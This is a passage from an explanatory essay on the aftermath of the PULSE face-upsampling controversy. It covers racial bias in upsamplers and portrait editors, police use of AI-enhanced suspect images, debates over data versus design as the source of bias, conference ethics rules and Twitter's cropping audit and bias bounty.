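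As the number of bits fell, the programs made African faces lighter, while other groups' skin changed much less. Qiu and colleagues detected this with classifiers for features such as skin type and eye shape. PSNR and SSIM, the pixel-by-pixel and local-pattern scores in the original PULSE paper, were almost identical for every race, so the Duke team might have found nothing even if it had split them by race.

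The researchers then trained the programs on two racially balanced datasets, FaceARG and FairFace. Training on FaceARG reduced the bias at intermediate rates, but training on FairFace didn't reduce it and sometimes made it worse. The researchers suspected that FairFace's varied poses made its faces harder to compress, or that skin types were unevenly represented within each race.

The researchers then trained a program only on African faces to test the influence of the data further. This is about as close as anyone has come to LeCun's imaginary Senegalese dataset. The program still made some faces too light. In a separate dataset with skin-type labels, 58% of the African faces were type 5 on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale and 39% were type 6, the darkest. If the training faces had a similar mix, the program would have learned to favour type 5. When the researchers trained it only on type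 6 faces, the colours were much closer to the originals.

LeCun could fairly cite this as support, because the skew again followed the majority in the training photographs. It gives less support to his remedy of equalising the categories, because a developer who had balanced the races perfectly would still have missed this skew.

Some of the measured bias came from the classifier. Blurring real photographs without compressing them led the classifier to assign more than 30% of African faces to a lighter skin type, compared with at most 6% for other groups. People were less easily misled, but they also noticed the lightening, and their accuracy in judging African skin types fell by 32% at the lowest rate.

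No type of program was consistently best. The diffusion-based programs changed African skin the most and the GAN-based program changed it the least, but the order was reversed for Asian eye shapes.

### Editing programs that start from a clear photograph

By 2026 many people were altering portraits with programs that follow written instructions. These programs start from a clear picture, so they don't have to infer the person's race, but they may still change it.

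*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available image editors on 84 FairFace portraits, 12 from each racial group. The 20 editing instructions, such as showing the person as a chief executive, a cleaner or a wheelchair user, did not mention race or skin. Two AI models that can interpret images scored the 5,040 results. By their scores, the editors lightened the skin in 62% to 71% of results. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asians and 44% for white people. Changes of race were much rarer, at 14% for Indian people and 1% for white people.

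These figures probably overstate the lightening. On a scale where 3 means no change, the AI judges gave a sample of 500 edits average scores of 3.46 to 3.64, depending on the editor. Human raters gave the same pictures 3.18 to 3.22, about a third as far from 3. But the human raters also found a significant difference between white people and everyone else, so the disparity does not depend on the AI judges alone. The researchers also chose instructions that would provoke stereotypes, and did not present their percentages as rates for ordinary use.

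Seo and colleagues tried adding a description of the person's visible features, including skin tone, to the start of each instruction, without changing the training data or the model. For the editor FLUX.2-dev, they reported that this lowered the race-change score by 1.48 points for Black people and 0.06 for white people, on a scale from 1 to 5. The direction is plausible, but the size is hard to reconcile with their other results. The reductions for the seven groups average about 0.87 points, but this editor's average score was 1.62 before the descriptions were added, so it could have fallen by at most 0.62.

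Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) ran a much larger test, with more reassuring results, in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*. They produced about a million images with six editors, including Google's Nano Banana. For each photograph, they asked for four everyday changes in a row, such as a new hairstyle, a hat or a turn of the head. Only two editors, Qwen-Edit and Flux-Dev, were consistently worse for one skin tone or gender at following instructions and keeping the person recognisable. However, almost all the editors made more unrequested changes to dark-skinned men and to older people.

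The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. A request for a hat is less likely to produce a stereotyped edit than a request for a cleaner. Nair and colleagues also checked identity with face-recognition software, which may still match a person whose skin has become lighter. Their count of unrequested changes covered hair, beards, hats, glasses and head direction, but not skin, so it would have missed the lightening that Seo's team measured. The sample of dark-skinned people was also small, at 31 celebrities.

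### AI-enhanced pictures of suspects and officers

In 2020, Fabian Offert predicted that police would end up using face upsampling despite the disclaimers. Police have since published AI-enhanced faces, though these were made with tools newer than PULSE.

On 11 September 2025, the sheriff's office of Washington County, Utah, posted a "much clearer image" of the suspect in the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk. It had a watermark from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The fact-checking site PolitiFact reported that the office later edited its post to say that the photograph appeared to be AI-enhanced. The German broadcaster DW compared the picture with the FBI's original and found a watch that the man had not been wearing, a meaningless symbol on his cap and an extra person in the background. His face had also lost its wrinkles. When another user asked Grok to improve one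 of the FBI's images, the result resembled the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro.

In January 2026, after a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, people on X asked Grok to remove the agent's mask from a picture, and the resulting face spread widely. The mask had completely hidden part of his face, so Grok had even less information about that part than PULSE had from its 16 by 16 pixel images. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who analyses digital images, warned in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) that a face enhanced this way may look clear but be useless for identifying anyone.

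A name shared by the owner of a Missouri gun shop and the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune began to circulate with the picture. Neither had any connection with the shooting, but both became targets. News organisations identified the agent as someone else. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, reported that the shop owner resembled the generated face, and that Meta removed his Facebook account and rejected his appeal. It is not clear where the name came from, so the picture may not have started the rumour, but a chance resemblance could have made it more convincing.

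These incidents are evidence that invented detail is dangerous, and it would remain so even if the software treated every race alike. At least one police force has drawn that conclusion. *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence* (Weston, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sheriff Drew Robinson's office in North Carolina took down an AI-altered picture it had posted to help identify people connected to a break-in at a motor speedway. Robinson announced that the office would stop using AI to enhance photographs of suspects.

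## What later researchers and institutions drew from the episode, 2020 to 2026

People cited PULSE as a lesson well before anyone had counted how often it changed a person's race. By July 2020, Zajko had cited it in *Conservative AI and social inequality* to argue against researchers who accept "the data" as the source of bias and treat social inequality as out of scope. Tan and colleagues published the first count in December. Much of the early commentary therefore discussed bias in general and used the Obama picture as an illustration.

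### Isbell's keynote

Charles Isbell, who had argued with LeCun in June, gave the opening keynote at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, on 7 December 2020. The talk was titled *You Can't Escape Hyperparameters and Latent Variables*. Hyperparameters are settings a developer chooses before training, and latent variables are influences on the data that nobody recorded. Both affect what a system does, whether or not its designer thinks about them.

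Isbell staged the talk as a version of *A Christmas Carol*. According to AIhub's *#NeurIPS2020 invited talks round-up* (2020), the computer scientist Michael Littman played Scrooge as a narrow-minded machine-learning theorist, and interviews with other researchers stood in for the ghosts of the field's past, present and future.

In his abstract, Isbell (2020) compared machine learning with older engineering fields that had to decide whether to take responsibility for harms such as a badly designed interface causing an aircraft disaster or a faulty controller giving a cancer patient a lethal dose of radiation. He thought machine learning had reached that point. Kahn (2020), in *A.I. needs to get real*, reported that Isbell wanted researchers to ask at the outset how a program will operate in the world, who will use it, on whom, and what could go wrong. Isbell also told them to stop leaving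 these questions to anthropology or political science. Arthur, a company that sells AI monitoring tools, noted that he had rejected the idea that bias is "only due to biased datasets".

In an interview that month, summarised by the machine-learning podcast TWIML (2020), he said that people in the field should stop thinking of themselves as compiler hackers. A compiler translates other people's code into instructions for a machine, and its author needn't know what the code is for. LeCun treated research a little like compiler writing when he suggested in June that bias was more a matter for engineers than for researchers.

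The abstract doesn't mention PULSE, but Isbell's questions would have helped the Duke team. If the team had asked whom people would use the program on, the answer would have included many people who looked nothing like the celebrities in the test set. But the questions would not have shown whether the photographs, the generator or the search caused the problem.

Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor, attended the same conference and drew the opposite conclusion. In an op-ed quoted in *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2020), he wrote that decisions were passing from biased humans to algorithms "mathematically incapable of bias", and that "militant liberals" wanted to take back control. This goes well beyond what LeCun said, since he had listed a model's architecture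 and objective among the sources of bias.

Catherine Stinson, who discusses the PULSE dispute in *Fuck the Algorithm*, thinks whether an algorithm can be biased depends on what "algorithm" means. Stinson finds it silly to call an algorithm biased if the word refers to bare mathematics, but obvious that one can be biased if it refers to a whole system in its social setting, such as a police force's face-recognition program. Stinson uses the word for something in between, a finite set of rules for performing a specific task, so the same rules may be fair for one task and discriminatory for another. PULSE's search is an algorithm in this sense, and it added to a generator's skew even though its formula contains nothing about race.

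Stinson also found that sorting biases by type was harder than it looked. The smartphone app Street Bump, for example, detected bumps during car journeys and reported them to help a city direct road repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so the app reported more bumps there. One might blame this bias on existing inequality, the technology, or a mismatch between the designers' expectations and the actual users. Stinson proposes asking instead at which stage a bias enters: choosing the problem, collecting data, designing the algorithm, building the model or using it. PULSE's critics had found fault at every stage, which helps explain why they could all be partly right and still disagree.

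### Gebru's departure from Google

Gebru left Google a few days before Isbell's keynote. She said the company had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Managers had asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, programs that learn to generate text from huge amounts of writing. Kahn reported that more than 6,000 people, including over 2,000 Google employees, signed a letter supporting her, and that some researchers said they would stop reviewing papers from Google.

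Tao and Varshney connect Gebru's departure to the PULSE dispute. They had already drafted their study of insiders and outsiders, using the June dispute as its example, and added her departure as a second case. They describe both as "boundary work", a sociologist's term for arguments over what counts as valid science. By their account, the managers Jeff Dean and Megan Kacholia objected that the paper adopted a "decolonial" perspective at the expense of technical ways to reduce bias. Emily Bender, the paper's first author, called the claim that such work was political and unscientific a "gate-keeping move". *The Batch* also linked the two events in *Representing the Underrepresented*, writing that Gebru and Google had parted "amid further disagreements around bias".

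Gebru's dispute with LeCun resembled her dispute with Dean and Kacholia, because in both she wanted to discuss harms that a technical fix would leave in place. But she could stop talking to LeCun, who worked for another company, whereas Dean and Kacholia had power over her job. Tao and Varshney's comparison suggests that the same disagreement recurred, but it is not evidence that the June argument contributed to her departure.

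### Hooker's examples of design choices

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, stated the technical side of the argument most clearly in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021). The essay doesn't discuss PULSE, but it disputes the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its data. Critics had attributed that belief to LeCun, who had disowned it.

Hooker first pointed out that a developer who wants to rebalance a dataset must know in advance which features cause the bias, and must have labels for those features and for anything that can stand in for them. This is rarely possible with large collections of images, text or video. Even racial categories differ from one dataset to the next. If developers can't fully repair the data, the remaining harm depends on how their model treats an imbalance, and Hooker gave several examples of ordinary design choices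 that make that harm worse.

Compression lets a model run on a phone or other small device. Developers delete some of a network's connections (pruning) or store its numbers less precisely (quantization), usually with little effect on overall accuracy. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Emily Denton and three colleagues found that compressed models nonetheless had disproportionately high errors on a small subset of examples, and that pruning did the most damage to underrepresented features.

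Another is differential privacy, a family of techniques that make it hard to tell whether any one person's record was in the training data. A model learns by adding up corrections from each example, and these techniques cap the size of each correction and add random noise. Hooker cites work by Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who found that this reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English.

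The cap matters because a model tends to make its largest errors on unfamiliar examples, which therefore call for the largest corrections. Suppose that 90 common faces each call for a correction of 0.5, and 10 rare faces each call for a correction of 5:

| | Common faces | Rare faces | Rare faces' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 90 × 0.5 = 45 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 53% |
| Cap of 1 | 90 × 0.5 = 45 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 18% |

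The cap applies equally to everyone, but only the rare faces lose by it.

Even the length of training matters, because networks tend to learn common patterns first and rare or difficult ones later. A developer who stops early loses mostly the rare ones. Hooker compared these trade-offs to building a house from a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room means smaller rooms elsewhere.

In each case the developer can change how errors are distributed across groups without changing the data, which refutes the idea that data alone determine bias. The examples are less damaging to LeCun's actual position. In all of them, groups are harmed because they are rare in the data, so a more balanced dataset would probably remove much of the harm. Hooker accepts that skewed data matter and attributes the errors reported in *Gender Shades* to them, but she argues that changing the design is often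 cheaper than collecting photographs and labels.

Later tests of upsamplers give her some support. In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, posterior sampling trained on the skewed photographs changed people's race much less often than PULSE did, even when PULSE was trained on balanced data. A developer with only the skewed photographs would therefore have done better to replace PULSE and its generator than to keep them and balance the data.

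Hooker also objected that blaming bias on the dataset lets people who design algorithms treat it as somebody else's job. Isbell had made the same complaint, but Hooker also offered a technical remedy. She suggested comparing a compressed model with the original and having people inspect the examples on which the two models' outputs differ. This gives an auditor a short list to check without requiring anyone to label race.

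Some later writers have taken Hooker's argument further than she did. *Bias in the Machine?*, a paper on AI ethics, cites her for the view that reducing bias is not enough to make a system ethical. It also argues that fairness can't be engineered, though Hooker was much more hopeful about engineering in her essay.

Deborah Raji, who had criticised the Duke team in June 2020, also returned to the subject in a Twitter thread. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what ‘algorithmic bias’ is* (2021) uses the thread to distinguish biased datasets, biased models and biased contexts. As an example of a biased context, it cites Alex Albright's finding that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a program's recommendation to grant bail when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white, a disparity that better data or a better model would not have corrected.

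### The case for starting with the data

The view that developers should work on the data first has also gained support since 2020. The best argument for it is that improving the data works. Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* reports that face programs work better on darker faces when companies train them on better data. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* reports that training on skewed photographs made upsampled faces considerably lighter than the originals, and that none of the five methods tested was worse at preserving race after training on balanced data.

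Repairing a dataset can also help many systems at once, because anyone who trains a model on the corrected version benefits without changing an algorithm. In 2020, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues removed racist and sexist labels from ImageNet, the collection on which much of computer vision depends. MIT withdrew another collection, Tiny Images, after outside researchers found that it was full of disparaging labels. *The Batch* discussed both cases alongside PULSE, though they involved offensive labels, whereas FFHQ's problem was who appeared in the photographs.

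The dataset from Senegal that LeCun imagined has also become easier to build. At NeurIPS in December 2020, Nvidia presented adaptive discriminator augmentation, a technique it said reduced the data needed to train a GAN by a factor of 10 to 20. Kahn reported that fewer than 1,500 images were enough to train a GAN to imitate art from New York's Metropolitan Museum. Maluleke and colleagues later used this technique with StyleGAN to train face generators on 12,000 photographs each, about a sixth as many as FFHQ contains.

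Gebru had herself argued for better data. Tao and Varshney quote a 2019 paper of hers, which warned that models can "reproduce or amplify unwanted societal biases reflected in datasets", and call this consistent with LeCun's argument. The word "amplify" is also compatible with Hooker's examples, but Gebru clearly thought that datasets mattered and objected to people who treated them as the whole problem.

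Collecting photographs can itself also cause harm. According to Prospect, Google allegedly sent contractors to American cities to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in exchange for $5 gift cards. The photographs might well have improved accuracy, and a researcher who looked only at error rates by race would have considered the project a success.

### Ethics rules at conferences

Several conferences introduced rules on social impact around the time of the PULSE controversy. The first and best-known was not a response to it, because NeurIPS announced in February 2020, four months before the Obama picture, that every paper must include a statement of its "potential broader impact". A post on the forum LessWrong by Ofer (2020), *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, discussed the requirement on 24 February.

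Researchers were already arguing about the NeurIPS requirement for societal impact statements in terms that reappeared in June. In VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), Roger Grosse, of the Vector Institute in Toronto, predicted that the statements would trivialise important issues. Raji called leaving such questions to ethics specialists "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". Joe Redmon, who co-created a widely used object-detection program, said he had given up computer vision research because of what others might do with it.

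Quartz's *Computer scientists will enforce rules for AI ethics* discussed the new rules in the context of George Floyd's death, which it said had made such questions more urgent. His death may explain some of the attention the rules received, but it came three months after the NeurIPS announcement.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), the conference's program chairs explained that authors had wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Authors use the checklist to report whether their paper describes its limitations, and it prompts them to consider negative effects, including on fairness. Answering "no" is not grounds for rejection, and the chairs told reviewers to reward candour. They gave authors an extra page and encouraged them to use it to discuss social impact.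 The chairs named model cards, which the PULSE team had also adopted, as one of their inspirations, but they did not name PULSE.

In 2022, CVPR, the conference where the Duke team had presented PULSE, added advice to its *Author Guidelines* on limitations, personal data and harm to society, acknowledging that NeurIPS and others had acted earlier. Reviewers had to check whether authors discussed these matters. CVPR's *Ethics Guidelines* cite the 2021 NeurIPS guidelines as their model, so any influence PULSE had on them was indirect. In later years, CVPR also let reviewers refer papers to an ethics committee.

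These rules probably would not have caught the problem with PULSE. Menon and colleagues had already mentioned in the conference version that a GAN might not cover every kind of face. The NeurIPS checklist rewards disclosure and doesn't require a test by race, so they could have truthfully ticked the box for limitations without running the program on a varied set of people. But a prompt about fairness might have led them to run such a test, and a reviewer looking for limitations might have asked who was in CelebA HQ.

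Tao and Varshney predicted that machine learning would either push out research on society or expand to include it, and they judged that the events of 2020 pointed mostly towards the first. The conferences moved some way towards the second by requiring technical researchers to discuss social effects in their own papers.

### PULSE in the incident databases

Two public records of harm from AI trace directly to the episode. The AI Incident Database lists it as Incident 165, dated 20 June 2020, based on the articles in The Verge and The Register. The entry correctly records that researchers disagreed about the source of the bias. It is less accurate in listing Duke's researchers as the system's deployers. They had published the code and invited the public to upload pictures, but people were using Malimonov's notebook that weekend. An automated classifier labelled the harm unintentional and listed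 the AI as its main cause, a view that almost nobody had defended in the June argument.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the episode in its own incident monitor as *AI Image Reconstruction Tool Exposes Racial Bias by Turning Black Faces White* (2020). The entry is about Malimonov's Face Depixelizer, and its AI-generated summary attributes the bias to "the tool's training data". The tool had no training data of its own, because it only searched the outputs of StyleGAN. Someone using the two databases to count how often bad data cause harm could therefore reach different answers about the same picture.

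### Twitter's crops and its bounty

Twitter faced a similar complaint a few months after PULSE and handled it differently. The site used a program to predict which part of a photograph people would look at first, and cropped the preview around that part. In September 2020 users noticed that the preview often showed a white face and left out a Black one. Some tested it with long images that had Senator Mitch McConnell at one end and Obama at the other.

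Twitter published an audit in May 2021. Clark (2021), in *Import AI 250*, reported that for certain pictures the program favored white people over Black people by 4% and women over men by 8%. Twitter released the code for its experiments and changed how it displayed photographs to rely less on machine learning. Clark praised this as rare and cited IBM's technical response to *Gender Shades* as an earlier example.

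The 4% figure means the program would have chosen the white person in at most about 54 of every 100 pairs. Someone would need around 1,200 pairs to have a good chance of distinguishing that from an even split, so a few dramatic tweets could not have established it. The disparity in PULSE was much easier to detect. At the rates Tan and colleagues measured, PULSE changed the race of about three in four Black faces and one in 200 white ones, so a dozen runs on each group would usually have revealed the difference.

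Duke's researchers added a section and a model card to their paper within about ten days, while Twitter's audit came after roughly eight months. But the audit measured what people had complained about, unlike the Duke team's table. Because Twitter controlled the whole product, it could also reduce the program's role instead of repairing the data or the algorithm, an option the Duke team lacked.

In August 2021 Twitter went further and offered prizes at the hacker conference DEF CON to people who could demonstrate harms in the cropping program. Software companies had long paid outsiders to report security flaws, and Twitter applied the same idea to bias. It gave critics the code, a deadline and a reason to test carefully, and it agreed in advance to hear unfavorable findings.

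Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student in Switzerland, won first prize. He used a version of StyleGAN to alter generated faces gradually and recorded how the program's scores changed. The program gave higher scores to faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. By varying the same face many times, he avoided comparing photographs that differed in lighting and background. His test still depended on StyleGAN changing one feature without changing others, which a generator trained on an uneven mix of faces may not always do.
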